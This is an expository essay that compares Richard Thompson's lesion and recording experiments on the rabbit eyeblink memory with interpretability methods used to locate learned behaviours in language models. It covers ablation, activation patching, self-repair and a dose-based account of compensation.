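# Locating a Learned Behaviour in a Neural Network with the Tests That Located the Rabbit's Eyeblink Memory

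## The rabbit eyeblink experiments and the parts of a neural network

Eyeblink conditioning is a simple form of learning in which an animal comes to blink at a tone that regularly comes just before a puff of air to the eye. The American neuroscientist Richard F. Thompson and his colleagues used it to try to find where a rabbit's brain stores one particular memory, starting at Harvard University in the 1970s and continuing at several Californian universities. They recorded from small regions of the brain, stimulated them with electric current, destroyed them and, later, switched them off temporarily while the animals trained. They concluded that the memory lies in the interpositus nucleus, a small cell group deep in the cerebellum, the structure at the back of the brain best known for coordinating movement.

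Researchers now similarly try to find which part of an artificial neural network is responsible for a behaviour it learned from examples, such as refusing certain requests. Like Thompson, they remove parts, record from them and activate them artificially. How much these tests prove about location depends on distinctions that Thompson's laboratory had to work out in its rabbit experiments.

### Lashley's problem

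Biologists use the word *engram*, or memory trace, for the lasting physical change that stores what an animal has learned. Richard Semon introduced the term in 1904. *Memory engrams* (2020) recounts that he proposed that an experience activates a subset of cells, that these cells undergo lasting chemical or physical changes, and that reactivating them brings the memory back.

The psychologist Karl Lashley (1890–1958) spent about three decades looking for engrams. According to Thompson's encyclopedia entry *Lashley, Karl (1890-1958)*, he started from two ideas common in the 1920s: that each psychological function has its own place in the brain, and that learning a response means forming a particular set of connections. If both were right, a surgeon should be able to find the connections for one habit and cut them out. Lashley trained rats in mazes of varying difficulty and removed pieces of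 the cerebral cortex, varying their size and position. He found that the position of the damage did not matter, which he called equipotentiality, and that its size did, especially in the difficult mazes, which he called mass action. In 1950 he wrote of sometimes feeling that "the necessary conclusion is that learning is just not possible". He did conclude that year, according to *Fifty years since Lashley's In search of the Engram* (2001), that memories spread across whole functional areas of the cortex.

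The rat experiments support less than that. Most investigators then followed Ivan Pavlov in assuming that learning happens in the cerebral cortex, so Lashley cut there, and cuts in the cortex cannot rule out a compact engram somewhere else. The maze was also a poor task for locating a memory. A rat can find its way through by sight, touch, smell or a memorised run of turns, and if it has learned all of these, it can still use the others after a small lesion removes one. The result would look the same if a single memory were spread over the whole cortex.

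Thompson, who in 1973 took over the Harvard professorship that Lashley had once held, studied Lashley's question with a different task. Thompson and Krupa (1994), in *Organization of Memory Traces in the Mammalian Brain*, credit Lashley with recognising the overriding difficulty, which is that nobody can analyse how the brain stores a memory until they know where it is stored, whether in one place or in many. To find out which synapses (the junctions between neurons) have grown stronger, a researcher has to know which ones to look at. Thompson and Krupa add that even a full account of the mechanism would not reveal what the memory is about. Working that out requires a map of the neurons around it.

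### Delay eyeblink conditioning

In the laboratory's standard procedure, a tone sounds for 350 milliseconds. A puff of air strikes the rabbit's cornea 250 milliseconds after the tone starts, and the two end together. Conditioning with this kind of overlap is called delay conditioning. In trace conditioning, a silent gap separates the tone from the puff, and the rabbit needs the hippocampus, which is important for many other kinds of memory, as well as the cerebellum.

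The tone is the conditioned stimulus (CS), a neutral signal that comes to predict the puff. The puff is the unconditioned stimulus (US), which makes the animal blink without any learning, and that reflex blink is the unconditioned response (UR). The conditioned response (CR) is the learned blink to the tone, which the trained animal makes before the puff arrives. The laboratory often measured how the nictitating membrane moved, a third eyelid that slides across a rabbit's eye as the eyeball pulls back. The choice of measure makes little difference, because the membrane, the eyeball and the outer lids move together almost perfectly, both within a trial and over training.

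A rabbit might blink at a tone only because repeated air puffs have made it jumpy. To rule this out, experimenters give a separate group of animals the same tones and puffs unpaired. Schreurs, O'Dell and Wang (2024), in *The Role of Cerebellar Intrinsic Neuronal Excitability, Synaptic Plasticity, and Perineuronal Nets*, note that these animals respond very little to the tone, which shows that the blink depends on the pairing.

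In *The History of Neuroscience in Autobiography*, Thompson describes spending years, before working with rabbits, on conditioning in the cat's spinal cord, which did not seem a satisfactory model of learning in an intact animal. Michael Patterson, a postdoctoral researcher, argued for Isidore Gormezano's rabbit preparation, and a few trained rabbits were enough to impress Thompson with how reliable the learned blink was.

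Besides being reliable, eyeblink conditioning lets the experimenter measure the reflex separately from the learned response, although the same motor system produces both. *The Role of the Cerebellum in Classical Conditioning of Discrete Behavioral Responses* (Thompson and Steinmetz, 2009) gives this as a major reason for using it. If an operation abolishes the learned response, a critic can object that the animal still remembers but can no longer close its eye. The experimenter can test this within a second by puffing air at the same animal's eye and seeing whether it closes. Lashley's maze experiments had no such check, so a rat that made errors after surgery might have forgotten the route or might have been partly blind.

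The reflex blink and the learned blink share muscles but differ in their timing and in what shapes them. The reflex begins 25 to 40 milliseconds after the puff, while the learned blink never begins sooner than about 90 to 100 milliseconds after the tone, even in a well-trained rabbit. The reflex is shaped by the strength and duration of the puff. The learned blink is shaped mainly by the interval between tone and puff, and over a wide range of intervals it peaks at about the time the puff is due. So whatever change stores the memory, the system that produces the learned blink must also hold information about time.

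### The circuit from tone to blink

The tone signal travels from the ear through the auditory nuclei of the brainstem to the pontine nuclei, groups of cells that collect signals from hearing, sight and touch. Pontine cells send axons called mossy fibres into the cerebellum. Some of these fibres end in the interpositus nucleus. Others end in the cerebellar cortex, the cerebellum's folded outer sheet, where they excite small granule cells. The granule cells contact the large Purkinje cells, which provide the cortex's output.

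The air puff excites the trigeminal nucleus, which receives sensation from the face. From there the signal takes two routes. One bypasses the cerebellum and runs to the motor nuclei that drive the eye muscles, producing the reflex blink. The other runs to the inferior olive, a brainstem structure whose axons, called climbing fibres, enter the cerebellum, wrap around Purkinje cells and send branches to the interpositus.

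Signals about the tone and the puff therefore meet in two places, the cerebellar cortex and the interpositus. Purkinje cells in the cortex inhibit interpositus cells, so a drop in Purkinje firing lets the interpositus fire more. The command for the learned blink leaves the interpositus through a bundle of fibres called the superior cerebellar peduncle, crosses to the red nucleus on the opposite side of the midbrain, and crosses back to the motor nuclei on the side of the trained eye. The same motor nuclei drive the reflex blink.

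The delays along this path roughly fit the behaviour. According to Thompson and Krupa, a touch signal takes about 20 milliseconds to reach the cerebellum, and the membrane starts to move about 50 milliseconds after electrical stimulation of the interpositus. With some processing time in between, these delays account for most of the 90 to 100 milliseconds that the learned blink needs. They also help explain why rabbits learn nothing when the tone leads the puff by less than about 80 milliseconds.

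The interpositus also sends inhibitory fibres back to the inferior olive, and as training proceeds the olive responds less and less to a puff that follows the tone. Thompson and Krupa suggest that the climbing fibres could in this way carry an error signal, which weakens as the animal learns to expect the puff.

Schreurs and colleagues think there is evidence for an engram in the cerebellum but note that not everyone accepts it. They cite investigators who think the interpositus adjusts the timing and performance of the learned blink but does not initiate it. The role of the cerebellar cortex is less settled. Thompson and Steinmetz place the essential trace in the interpositus, but acknowledge that learning also changes the cortex and that nobody knows exactly what those changes encode.

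### Weights, activations and components

An artificial neural network is a long calculation containing a great many adjustable numbers. An input, such as a piece of text, enters as lists of numbers, and a series of layers transforms these lists one after another. In the simplest kind of layer the rule is

*a* = *f*(*Wx*)

where *x* is the list that comes in, *W* is a table of weights, *f* is a simple fixed function (for instance, one that turns negative numbers into zero) and *a* is the list that goes out. The numbers in *a* are the layer's activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, whereas the network calculates its activations afresh each time. A large language model stacks dozens of layers. In most designs each contains attention heads, which move information from one position in the text to another, and a block of neurons that processes the information at each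 position.

Training sets the weights. A program runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this many times. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained network on a narrower set of examples, and developers use it to turn a general predictor of text into an assistant with particular habits. If *W*₀ is the set of all weights before fine-tuning and *W*₁ the set afterwards, the difference *W*₁ − *W*₀ is a complete record of what fine-tuning changed. Thompson had no such record for a rabbit. However, the network has no part that corresponds to the climbing fibres, because the training program computes the error signal and applies it from outside, and the signal is absent once training stops.

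A question similar to Lashley's about the cortex arises for neural networks. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compare the methods of neuroscience with those of interpretability research, the study of how networks produce their outputs. Using deception in AI systems as an example, they ask, among other things, whether the representations behind it are in particular parts of the system or distributed throughout. To answer that, researchers must first define what counts as a part.

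Researchers may locate a behaviour in a single neuron, an attention head, a chosen set of weights or a direction in activation space, and the word *component* covers all of these. A layer's activations form a list of numbers, which one can picture as a point in a space with one dimension per number. A direction is a fixed pattern across those numbers. When a direction corresponds to something people can interpret, researchers call it a learned feature. He and colleagues give the examples of edge detectors in vision models and the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. Features need not correspond to single neurons, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things.

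The choice among them has no real parallel in the rabbit, where a lesion removes cells together with everything those cells do. In a network, an experimenter can also remove a pattern of activity that several neurons share while leaving the neurons themselves active. Suppose two neurons have activations 3 and 1. The part of their activity along the direction in which both rise equally is (2, 2). Subtracting it leaves (1, −1), so both neurons are still active but the shared pattern is gone. Two people who disagree about whether "that part" is responsible for a behaviour may therefore have removed different kinds of thing.

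Researchers intervene on a network's activity in three main ways. Ablation replaces a component's output with zero, an average or a value from another input, to see what the network can no longer do. Activation patching copies a component's activity from one run of the network into another. Steering adds a chosen direction to the network's activity while it runs.

### Where a behaviour is stored and where it is expressed

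A neural network stores a learned behaviour in the weights whose change during training produced it, and expresses the behaviour through its activity on a given run. A rabbit's brain likewise stores the learned blink in lasting changes in and among neurons, which persist while the animal sleeps, and expresses it through the firing that moves the eyelid when the tone sounds.

Even in a two-layer network, the layer whose activity tracks a learned behaviour may not be the layer that training changed. Suppose fine-tuning alters only the first layer's weights. The second layer now receives different inputs, so its activations will generally change too, and they may track the new behaviour closely. Someone who only recorded activity could wrongly pick the second layer as the site of the memory. Ablating that layer would also abolish the behaviour, which would seem to confirm the mistake.

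The two senses are easy to confuse. ICLR Blogposts' *In Search of the Engram in LLMs* applies the word engram to a small set of weights changed by fine-tuning, which is a claim about storage, and then to a layer identified by a patching experiment. In its simplified account of that experiment, researchers record a model's activity on a sentence about the Eiffel Tower, copy one layer's activity into a run on a sentence about the Colosseum, and look for the layer at which the answer switches from Rome to Paris. A switch shows that the information is present in that layer's activity, but weights in any earlier layer could have put it there.

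Thompson's group ran into the same difficulty in the 1970s. At Harvard they set out to map the brains of well-trained rabbits in steps of one millimetre, looking for activity that rises and falls in the shape of the blink. They began with the hippocampus, where neurons fired massively during eyeblink conditioning and, as Thompson recalls, their activity had all the properties of a memory trace. Yet rabbits without a hippocampus learned and kept the standard delay response. Thompson writes that this apparent paradox troubled the laboratory for years. The group then mapped the other major brain systems. Outside the hippocampus and the motor nuclei, the cerebellum showed such activity most prominently. Some cells in the interpositus begin to fire more before the learned blink, typically about 50 milliseconds before it starts, and the rise and fall of their firing matches the blink that follows.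 The laboratory called this pattern a neuronal model of the response.

Other regions show the neuronal model too, including the pontine nuclei, which lie on the tone's path into the cerebellum. Thompson and Steinmetz report that the pattern in the pontine nuclei disappears when experimenters switch off the interpositus or the red nucleus, so it must travel back to the pontine cells from further along the circuit. The position of these cells could therefore mislead a researcher into placing the memory there. A language model of the usual design is simpler in this respect, because signals move only from earlier layers to later ones within a single pass. A later layer can affect an earlier one only through text that the model has already produced.

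### What each rabbit test was meant to show

Thompson and Krupa assign each method a limited role. A permanent lesion that abolishes the learned response but leaves the animal able to perform it identifies a structure that the memory needs, but doesn't show what the structure does for the memory. Recording identifies places that receive signals about both stimuli and whose activity changes with learning, and it rules out others. Electrical stimulation, used in place of the tone or the puff, helps to identify circuitry that is sufficient for the learning. Reversible inactivation was meant to find the memory within that circuit. The experimenter trains a naive animal while one region is switched off, then restores the region and measures savings, the proportion of training the animal no longer needs because of the earlier sessions. If there are no savings, the region either stores the memory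 or is a necessary relay to the place that does. If the animal performs fully from the first session after the region is restored, the memory formed elsewhere and the region only helps to express it.

Thompson and Krupa hold that lesions, recording and stimulation can together identify the essential circuit but cannot settle where in it the memory lies. For example, the red nucleus is a relay on the way to the eyelid, but the results of these three methods alone make it look very much like the place where the memory is stored. Destroying it abolishes the learned blink and leaves the reflex intact, as destroying the interpositus does. Its cells display the neuronal model, and stimulating it electrically makes a rabbit blink.

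Later engram research added a criterion called reactivation, which follows Semon's idea that switching the right cells back on should bring the memory back. Investigators now tag the cells that are active while an animal learns, then use light to excite or silence only those cells. In *Deconstruction of a memory engram reveals distinct ensembles recruited at learning*, silencing cells tagged during a shock, or while the animals froze in fear, reduced freezing in a later recall session, but silencing cells tagged before the shock did not. Thompson's laboratory had no such tags and used electrodes, which drive whatever cells and fibres lie near the tip. Current in the interpositus makes even an untrained rabbit blink, so a blink produced that way cannot count as recall of a memory. Activation patching replays activity recorded in an actual run of the network, so it is closer to reactivation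 than to electrode stimulation.

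## Necessity: what it shows when removing a part abolishes the behaviour

Thompson's laboratory first linked the learned blink to the interpositus nucleus by destroying the nucleus. Lesion experiments rest on the inference that if an animal could do something before the operation and cannot do it afterwards, it needed the tissue that the surgeon destroyed. Many disputes over such results are about what counts as losing the ability and exactly which tissue the surgeon destroyed. The same two questions arise when someone ablates part of a network.

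### A definition of necessity

A component is necessary for a behaviour if the behaviour disappears when an experimenter removes the component and leaves the rest in place. To test this, the experimenter has to choose four things: the behaviour *B*, a measure *M* that expresses it as a number, a threshold *θ* below which it counts as gone, and a kind of removal *R*. Relative to those choices, a component *C* is necessary for *B* if

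*M*(intact) ≥ *θ* and *M*(after *R* on *C*) < *θ*

With an animal, the experimenter also has to choose when to test, because a rabbit that fails on the first day after surgery may succeed after two weeks of retraining.

Whether a part is necessary can depend on how the behaviour is defined. Thompson and Krupa report that lesions of the pontine nuclei can abolish the learned blink to a tone but leave the learned blink to a light intact. Lesions of the interpositus abolish both. Those pontine cells are therefore necessary if the behaviour is blinking at the tone, but not if it is blinking at whatever signal predicts the puff.

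How the behaviour is measured matters just as much. According to Thompson and Steinmetz, only one study, by Koekkoek and colleagues in 2003, claimed that learned blinks survive interpositus lesions. The study used mice and, as the signal, a 10 kHz tone, which startles mice. The surviving blinks began about 20 milliseconds after the tone, as startle blinks do, whereas learned blinks take about 100 milliseconds to begin. Startle blinks need no learning and do not depend on the cerebellum. Thompson and Steinmetz think the lesions did abolish the learned blinks and the investigators were counting startles.

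The threshold matters when a deficit is partial. After incomplete interpositus lesions, rabbits make fewer, weaker and later learned blinks, and retraining does not reverse this. Schreurs and colleagues cite experiments by Welsh and Harvey in which interpositus lesions changed the timing and size of learned blinks without eliminating them. Thompson and Krupa mention the same experiments alongside their own incomplete lesions, and say that the learned blink disappears only if the critical region is completely destroyed. Part of this disagreement may therefore come from differences in how much tissue the lesions destroyed. Welsh and Harvey also reported changes in the reflex, which raises the separate question of whether the animals could still perform a blink.

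### The interpositus lesions

In 1981 David McCormick, Thompson and their colleagues reported two kinds of lesion in trained rabbits. In some rabbits they sucked out a large piece of the cerebellum on the side of the trained eye. In others they burned a smaller hole around the interpositus by passing current through an electrode. Both operations abolished the learned blink and left the reflex blink unchanged. The rabbits could still learn with the other eye, so the surgery had not left them too ill or inattentive to learn. The next year Lincoln and colleagues reported that rabbits given the lesion before any training never learned to blink with the eye on that side.

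Burning tissue also cuts axons that pass through it. In these rabbits, it made cells in the inferior olive degenerate. The olive carries the signal about the air puff, so damage there could have caused the loss of the learned blink. Kainic acid avoids this problem because it kills nerve cells near the point of injection but does little harm to passing fibres. Lavond and colleagues used it to destroy as little as about 1 cubic millimetre in the front, outer part of the interpositus, and the learned blink still disappeared. The deficit must therefore come from losing cells in that spot.

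The critical region may be smaller still. Thompson and Steinmetz describe a trained rabbit in which experimenters recorded from a single interpositus neuron, then passed 50 microamperes through the electrode for ten seconds to mark the recording site. The current made the eye close fully. Afterwards the learned blink was permanently lost, but the reflex remained. They estimate that the damage covered considerably less than a cubic millimetre. The observation is unpublished, and the electrical lesion may also have destroyed fibres passing through the site, which kainic acid spares.

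The loss also lasts. Thompson and Krupa mention rabbits that were retrained periodically for up to eight months without producing one learned blink on the side of the lesion, and the later review by Thompson and Steinmetz extends this to daily training for up to twelve months. Such long retraining rules out two objections to a lesion result. If surgery had only disturbed healthy tissue nearby, the blink should have returned as that tissue recovered. If another region could have taken over, it should have done so during months of pairing the tone with the puff. Rabbits left for 30 days before the operation kept the learned blink with no loss, and an interpositus lesion at that point still abolished it, so the memory had not moved elsewhere.

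Other species may recover more. Rats that lose the half of the cerebellum on the side of the trained eye are severely impaired but partly relearn the blink.

### Why the whole path passes the test

The interpositus is one of several structures whose destruction has this effect. Thompson and Krupa, and Thompson and Steinmetz, report the following results for lesions in trained rabbits.

| Part destroyed | What it carries | Learned blink afterwards |
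|---|---|---|
| Pontine nuclei (regions serving hearing) | Signal about the tone | Gone to a tone, still present to a light |
| Middle cerebellar peduncle | Mossy fibres from the pontine nuclei into the cerebellum | Gone to every kind of signal |
| Interpositus nucleus | Signals about tone and puff; command for the blink | Gone to every kind of signal |
| Superior cerebellar peduncle | Command leaving the interpositus | Gone |
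| Red nucleus | Command on its way to the motor nuclei | Gone |
| Inferior olive (region for the face) | Signal about the puff | Fades over days of further training |

The two peduncles are bundles of axons, and few people would look for a memory in a cable. Yet cutting either of them abolishes the learned blink as thoroughly as destroying the interpositus. The reason is that these parts act in series. Suppose that a signal passes through three links which multiply it by *a*, *b* and *c*, so that

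blink = *a* × *b* × *c* × tone

Suppose also that *a* and *c* were 1 from birth, and that training changed only *b*, from 0 to 1. The memory is then in *b*. Setting *a*, *b* or *c* to zero abolishes the blink, so even a careful test cannot single out *b*. Retraining does not help either, because a rabbit with a severed output path cannot show what it has learned. A necessity test can therefore identify the parts of the path from tone to blink, but not which of them training changed.

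Damage to the inferior olive has a different effect from damage to the other parts. After a small lesion there, a trained rabbit keeps blinking at the tone for some time, but the blink fades as paired training continues, as though the experimenters had stopped delivering the puff. A rabbit needs the olive to learn the response and to keep it, but apparently not to perform it on a given trial. Yeo and colleagues, however, saw the blink vanish at once after olive lesions, which would suggest that the rabbit does need the olive to perform it. Thompson and Steinmetz reply that those lesions were larger, and that extensive damage to the olive temporarily disrupts the whole cerebellar circuit. If they are right, the immediate loss was a side effect of the lesion, and removing part of a network can have similar side effects.

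A removal is also informative when the behaviour survives it. Mauk and Thompson cut through the brains of trained rabbits above the red nucleus, disconnecting the entire cerebral cortex, where Lashley had looked for memories. The rabbits still blinked at the tone unless the cut damaged the red nucleus. So they did not need the cortex to perform the response. The cortex could still hold a second copy of the memory, because removing one of two redundant stores would not abolish the behaviour.

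Many parts of a neural network are necessary for a behaviour but have nothing to do with learning it. For example, a language model ends with a table of weights that turns the last layer's activity into scores for possible next words, and zeroing that table would abolish refusal of harmful requests along with every other behaviour. Parts that serve only one behaviour are harder to interpret, since they may merely express a change that training made in an earlier layer.

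### Replacing a component's activity in a network

The problem of passing fibres is easier to avoid in a network than in a brain. In a typical language model, each attention head and each block of neurons adds its output to a running total, the residual stream, which later layers read. Erasing the running total at some layer removes everything that earlier components wrote there, much as burning tissue destroys the fibres that cross it. Replacing only what one head adds leaves what the earlier components wrote intact, which is closer to a kainic acid lesion.

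The experimenter has to choose a replacement, however, because the calculation needs a number in that place. The usual choices are zero (zero ablation), an average over many inputs (mean ablation) or the value from another input (resample ablation). Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that each one adds an uncontrolled amount of something else, although people often treat them as interchangeable ways of deleting a component's contribution.

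Each method can produce activity that doesn't occur in normal use. Zero is an ordinary value for some components, but it is extreme for a neuron that is always between 3 and 5. An average can also be a value that never occurs. For example, a neuron that is at 0 on half of its inputs and at 10 on the others has a mean of 5. A resampled value has occurred before, but perhaps never alongside the same surrounding activity. One head may then supply information about one sentence while the rest of the network processes another. Later layers learned to respond to combinations that arise in normal use, so their response to an abnormal one may be poor evidence of what the component was for. Large lesions of the inferior olive may have caused the same problem in the rabbit.

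Ahmad and colleagues put all these replacements on one scale. They work with pairs of inputs that differ in a single respect, in their case a true statement and a false one with otherwise identical wording. Let *a*(*x*) be the component's activity on the statement being tested and *a*(*x′*) its activity on the partner. Halfway between the two lies the midpoint *m*, and the contrast is Δ = *a*(*x′*) − *a*(*x*). Putting in the value *v* then gives a dose of

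λ = 2(*m* − *v*) / Δ

At λ = 1 the component keeps its normal activity. At λ = 0 its activity is midway between its values for the two statements, so it carries no information about which one the model is reading. At λ = −1 it has its activity for the partner statement, as it would under activation patching.

Two invented pairs show how widely the dose can vary. In the first, the component's activity is 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one. In the second it is 4.6 and 4.4. Its average over the whole dataset is 4, and a statement drawn at random for resampling happens to give 6. The doses for the two true statements are then:

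| Replacement | First pair (5 and 3) | Second pair (4.6 and 4.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Zero ablation, *v* = 0 | −4 | −45 |
| Mean ablation, *v* = 4 | 0 | −5 |
| Resample ablation, *v* = 6 | +2 | +15 |

Mean ablation removes the signal exactly in the first pair and reverses it five times over in the second, because the formula divides by the contrast and the second pair has hardly any. Resampling happens to strengthen the signal in both. Under zero ablation, Δ changes sign for the false statement in the first pair, and the dose becomes +4. Zero ablation therefore pushes the model towards "false" on true statements and even further towards "false" on false ones. The dose averages 0 over both kinds, so the result could be mistaken for clean removal of the signal, although the signal wasn't cleanly removed for either statement.

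The cleanest test of necessity in this framework sets λ = 0 separately for every pair. This requires giving each input a partner that differs from it only in the relevant respect. Such partners are easy to construct for true and false statements of fact, but much harder for a behaviour such as flattery.

### Recovery after lesions of lobule HVI

Thompson's laboratory and its critics found necessity hardest to judge in the cerebellar cortex, because the behaviour came back after removal. They disagreed about lobule HVI, an area of cortex only a few millimetres above the interpositus. It receives signals about both the tone and the puff, and its Purkinje cells send their axons down to the interpositus.

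Yeo, Hardiman and Glickstein, in *Classical conditioning of the nictitating membrane response of the rabbit*, trained 20 rabbits to respond to a light and to white noise, using a shock near the eye instead of the puff. They then destroyed parts of the cerebellar cortex on one side and spared the nuclei underneath. Small lesions of HVI abolished the learned response to both signals and left the reflex intact. Larger lesions of the posterior lobe that spared HVI did not impair the learned response. By the usual standard, this makes HVI necessary. But McCormick and Thompson had already removed much of the cortex on one side, including HVI, and found that the learned blink survived if the deep nuclei were spared.

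Thompson and Steinmetz trace part of the disagreement to how long the rabbits were trained after surgery. Yeo and colleagues trained theirs for five days. In 1987 Lavond and colleagues used similar training conditions but continued for ten. The learned response disappeared at first, as it had in Yeo's rabbits, then returned, sooner to the sound than to the light, and by the tenth day it had recovered completely to both. HVI therefore looks necessary after five days of training but not after ten.

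The choice of measure also made a difference. Yeo's group measured the size of the responses, whereas most others counted the trials that produced one. *Recoverable and nonrecoverable deficits in conditioned responses after cerebellar cortical lesions* (Harvey, Welsh, Yeo and colleagues, 1993) reports both measures for 11 rabbits that had lost most of HVI on one side. In the first session after surgery, learned responses were 52 per cent less frequent and 53 per cent smaller, and the two deficits were closely correlated (0.82). Over the following sessions, frequency returned to the level of the control animals but size did not, and by the twelfth session the correlation was no longer significant.

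Harvey and colleagues conclude that the cerebellar cortex cannot be the single essential site for the response. They add that HVI's role may include something learned, but that lesions cannot settle this. Lavond and Steinmetz support the first conclusion by showing that almost all rabbits that lost HVI before training still learned, though slowly and with much smaller blinks. Removing far more cortex does greater and sometimes permanent damage, particularly to timing. In some animals the eye closed and opened again before the puff arrived, so the blink no longer protected it, though it would still be counted as a learned response.

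Differences in surgery may explain part of the disagreement. Many input fibres reach the interpositus from above, so a lesion of HVI that goes slightly too deep could cut them. The interpositus is also so delicate that inserting a recording electrode has sometimes impaired the learned blink. Conversely, HVI is large, and a surgeon who leaves some of it behind may mistake blinks that depend on the remaining tissue for recovery. Thompson and Steinmetz considered the matter unresolved in 2009.

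### Self-repair in language models, 2022 to 2024

Researchers who ablated parts of language models soon saw something that looked like recovery within a single run. In 2022 Wang and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small, an early language model, completes sentences such as "After Anna and Tom left the office, Tom handed the keys to". They identified attention heads that copy the correct name, Anna, into the output, and called them name movers. When they ablated these heads, the model could still do the task fairly well. Other heads, which they called backup name movers, contributed more than before. A third group, the negative name movers, normally make the correct name less likely, and this effect became weaker.

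Ahmad and colleagues summarise similar reports that followed. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues saw whole layers compensate for one another in Chinchilla 7B, a language model from DeepMind, and named this the Hydra effect. In the same model, late layers of neurons reduced the score of the highest-scoring word. McDougall and colleagues found a head in GPT-2 Small that similarly suppresses the word the model is about to predict. If an ablation lowers that word's score, the head suppresses it less, and some of the lost score returns.

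Cody Rushing and Neel Nanda carried out the most systematic of these studies in 2024. They attributed part of self-repair to a step near the end of the network that rescales the running total to a standard size. When an ablation makes the total smaller, this step scales up whatever remains. They attributed another part to a few late neurons that counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is removed. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

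The effect complicates a test of necessity, whatever its cause. An experimenter who sees the behaviour decline only slightly after an ablation will rate the component as unimportant, even if it contributed a great deal before its removal. The early studies also compared only two conditions, component present and component ablated, so they could not show the shape of the response. They therefore could not distinguish a backup part that became active only after the ablation from a part that had been opposing the component all along.

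### Compensation as a standing opposition

Ahmad and colleagues used the dose scale to tell these possibilities apart. They asked four open models, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false. They drew the true statements from a collection of about 1,200 known facts and made a false partner for each by swapping its attribute for another of the same type. They kept only the pairs that the model judged correctly, which left between 478 and 598 per model in the main experiments. They measured the verdict margin, which is the average score the model gives to the right answer words minus the average score it gives to the wrong ones.

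They first searched the weights for neurons and other directions whose output raises or lowers the score of words connected with truth or falsity, then tested which of these supported the correct verdict. In each model they found a tiny core, consisting of one neuron in Llama-3-8B and two in each of the others. Replacing the core's activity with its value from the partner statement reduced the margin by between 52.7 and 56.6 per cent, a large share for one or two neurons out of hundreds of thousands. However, the swap supplies the opposite signal as well as removing the original, so neutralising the core would presumably reduce the margin less.

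The main experiment concerned what components further along do when the core's signal changes. The procedure has two steps. The experimenters first set the core to a chosen dose. With the core held there, they replaced the activity of one downstream direction with its value on the partner statement, under the mirror-image dose, and noted how much margin the model lost. That loss, *E*, is what the direction contributes to the correct verdict at that dose, and it is negative if the direction works against the verdict. Repeating this at several doses gave values that lie close to a straight line:

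*E*(λ) = own + γλ

The term "own" is what the direction contributes independently of the core, and γ is how strongly the core's signal acts on the verdict through that direction. Ahmad and colleagues call the direction a relay if γ is positive, meaning it passes the core's signal on, and a counterweight if γ is negative, meaning it opposes the core.

An emergency backup should give a different curve, flat while the core is working and rising only after some point of failure. A straight line means that the opposition is already there while the core is working. One Gemma neuron was already opposing the verdict with the core intact, when its contribution was −2.1. Between doses of 1 and −1, its contribution rose roughly in a straight line as the core's signal weakened and then reversed, and at a strongly reversed dose it was +3.9. Measuring only the two ends could make this neuron look like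 an emergency backup.

Of the 81 downstream directions that the core could reach, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, 52 of them counterweights and 16 relays. Ahmad and colleagues fitted each line to the doses 1, 0 and −1, then tested it on held-out doses halfway between them. The median error was 9 per cent of each direction's range. The weights alone also partly predicted γ, which tended to be larger when the core's output lined up better with what a downstream direction reads, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. This is hard to reconcile with a process that begins only after damage. The rescaling step that Rushing and Nanda described accounted for at most 4.5 per cent of the compensation checked here.

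The four models did only one task, and the experimenters read the answer at a single word, so what happens when a model writes at length remains open. The response is linear only for doses between −1 and 1, and it levels off beyond full reversal. Ahmad and colleagues chose the 81 directions because the words they promote or suppress are easy to interpret, so the ratio of counterweights to relays may not be typical of the whole network. The held-back doses lie between the fitted ones, so other smooth curves might have passed the same test. They also revisited the name-copying task in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads within reach of the intervention followed the law, all as counterweights. That is good evidence that much of the "backup" described in 2022 was a standing opposition. However, three heads did not fit, and two tasks are a small basis for claiming that self-repair in general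 has a single explanation.

### What the missing margin measures

An invented example shows how a counterweight distorts a test of necessity. Suppose that a model's verdict margin is

margin = 3 + 4λ − 1.5λ

The 3 comes from parts that do not depend on the core. The core adds 4λ directly, and a counterweight that reads the core's signal subtracts 1.5λ. In normal operation λ is 1 and the margin is 5.5. When an experimenter removes the core's signal, λ falls to 0 and the margin falls to 3, a loss of 2.5 even though the core was directly contributing 4. The difference of 1.5 arises because the counterweight no longer has a signal to multiply. Its coefficient is still −1.5, so it has not changed to make up for the loss, although the result looks as if other parts are compensating.

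To recover the figure of 4, the experimenter can remove the core's signal and hold the counterweight at its normal output of −1.5. The margin then falls by 4, to 3 + 0 − 1.5 = 1.5. This loss measures how much the core itself contributes, whereas necessity concerns the loss of 2.5, which measures how much the verdict depends on the core's signal in the network as it actually operates. If the counterweight's coefficient were −4, removing the core's signal would change nothing, and an experimenter who relied on ablation alone would miss the core.

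The example also shows that whether a part counts as necessary depends on how it is removed. Suppose the experimenter counts the behaviour as gone when the margin falls below 1. Neutralising the core leaves a margin of 3, so by that test the core is not necessary. Swapping in the partner's activity sets λ to −1 and leaves a margin of 3 − 4 + 1.5 = 0.5, so by that test the core is necessary.

### Relearning after damage

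The rabbits that lost lobule HVI recovered over days of further training. When an experimenter ablates part of a network, the weights stay fixed, so the network cannot relearn the behaviour, and any behaviour that survives must depend on connections formed in earlier training. Calling both results "recovery" hides this difference. To match the rabbit experiment more closely, an experimenter would ablate a component, keep it ablated and continue training until the behaviour returns.

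In the rabbit, the first session after surgery is the closest match to a network ablation, because the animal has had little chance to relearn. In the experiment by Harvey and colleagues, about half of the usual number of learned responses remained in that session, and the rest returned over the following sessions. The remaining responses could have come from pathways that bypass HVI. Some might also reflect an opposition like that found in networks, because Purkinje cells inhibit the interpositus, so removing some of them removes inhibition as well as whatever the cortex had learned. Counting blinks after a lesion cannot separate these contributions. In a network, the experimenter can set the core's signal to several levels and plot the response. The experimenter should also state whether any training took place between the ablation and the test.

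## Selectivity: losing the learned behaviour or losing the ability to perform it

A rabbit that no longer blinks at a tone after surgery may have lost the memory, or it may have kept the memory but lost something it needs to act on it, such as hearing, alertness or the strength to close its eye. Psychologists call the first a failure of learning and the second a failure of performance. A test of necessity cannot distinguish them, because the learned blink disappears in both cases.

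A test of selectivity is meant to show whether an intervention removed the learned behaviour or the ability to perform it. An intervention is selective if it changes the learned behaviour but spares other abilities, including the ability to produce the same output. Nobody can test every other ability, so the value of the result depends on which ones the experimenter chooses to test.

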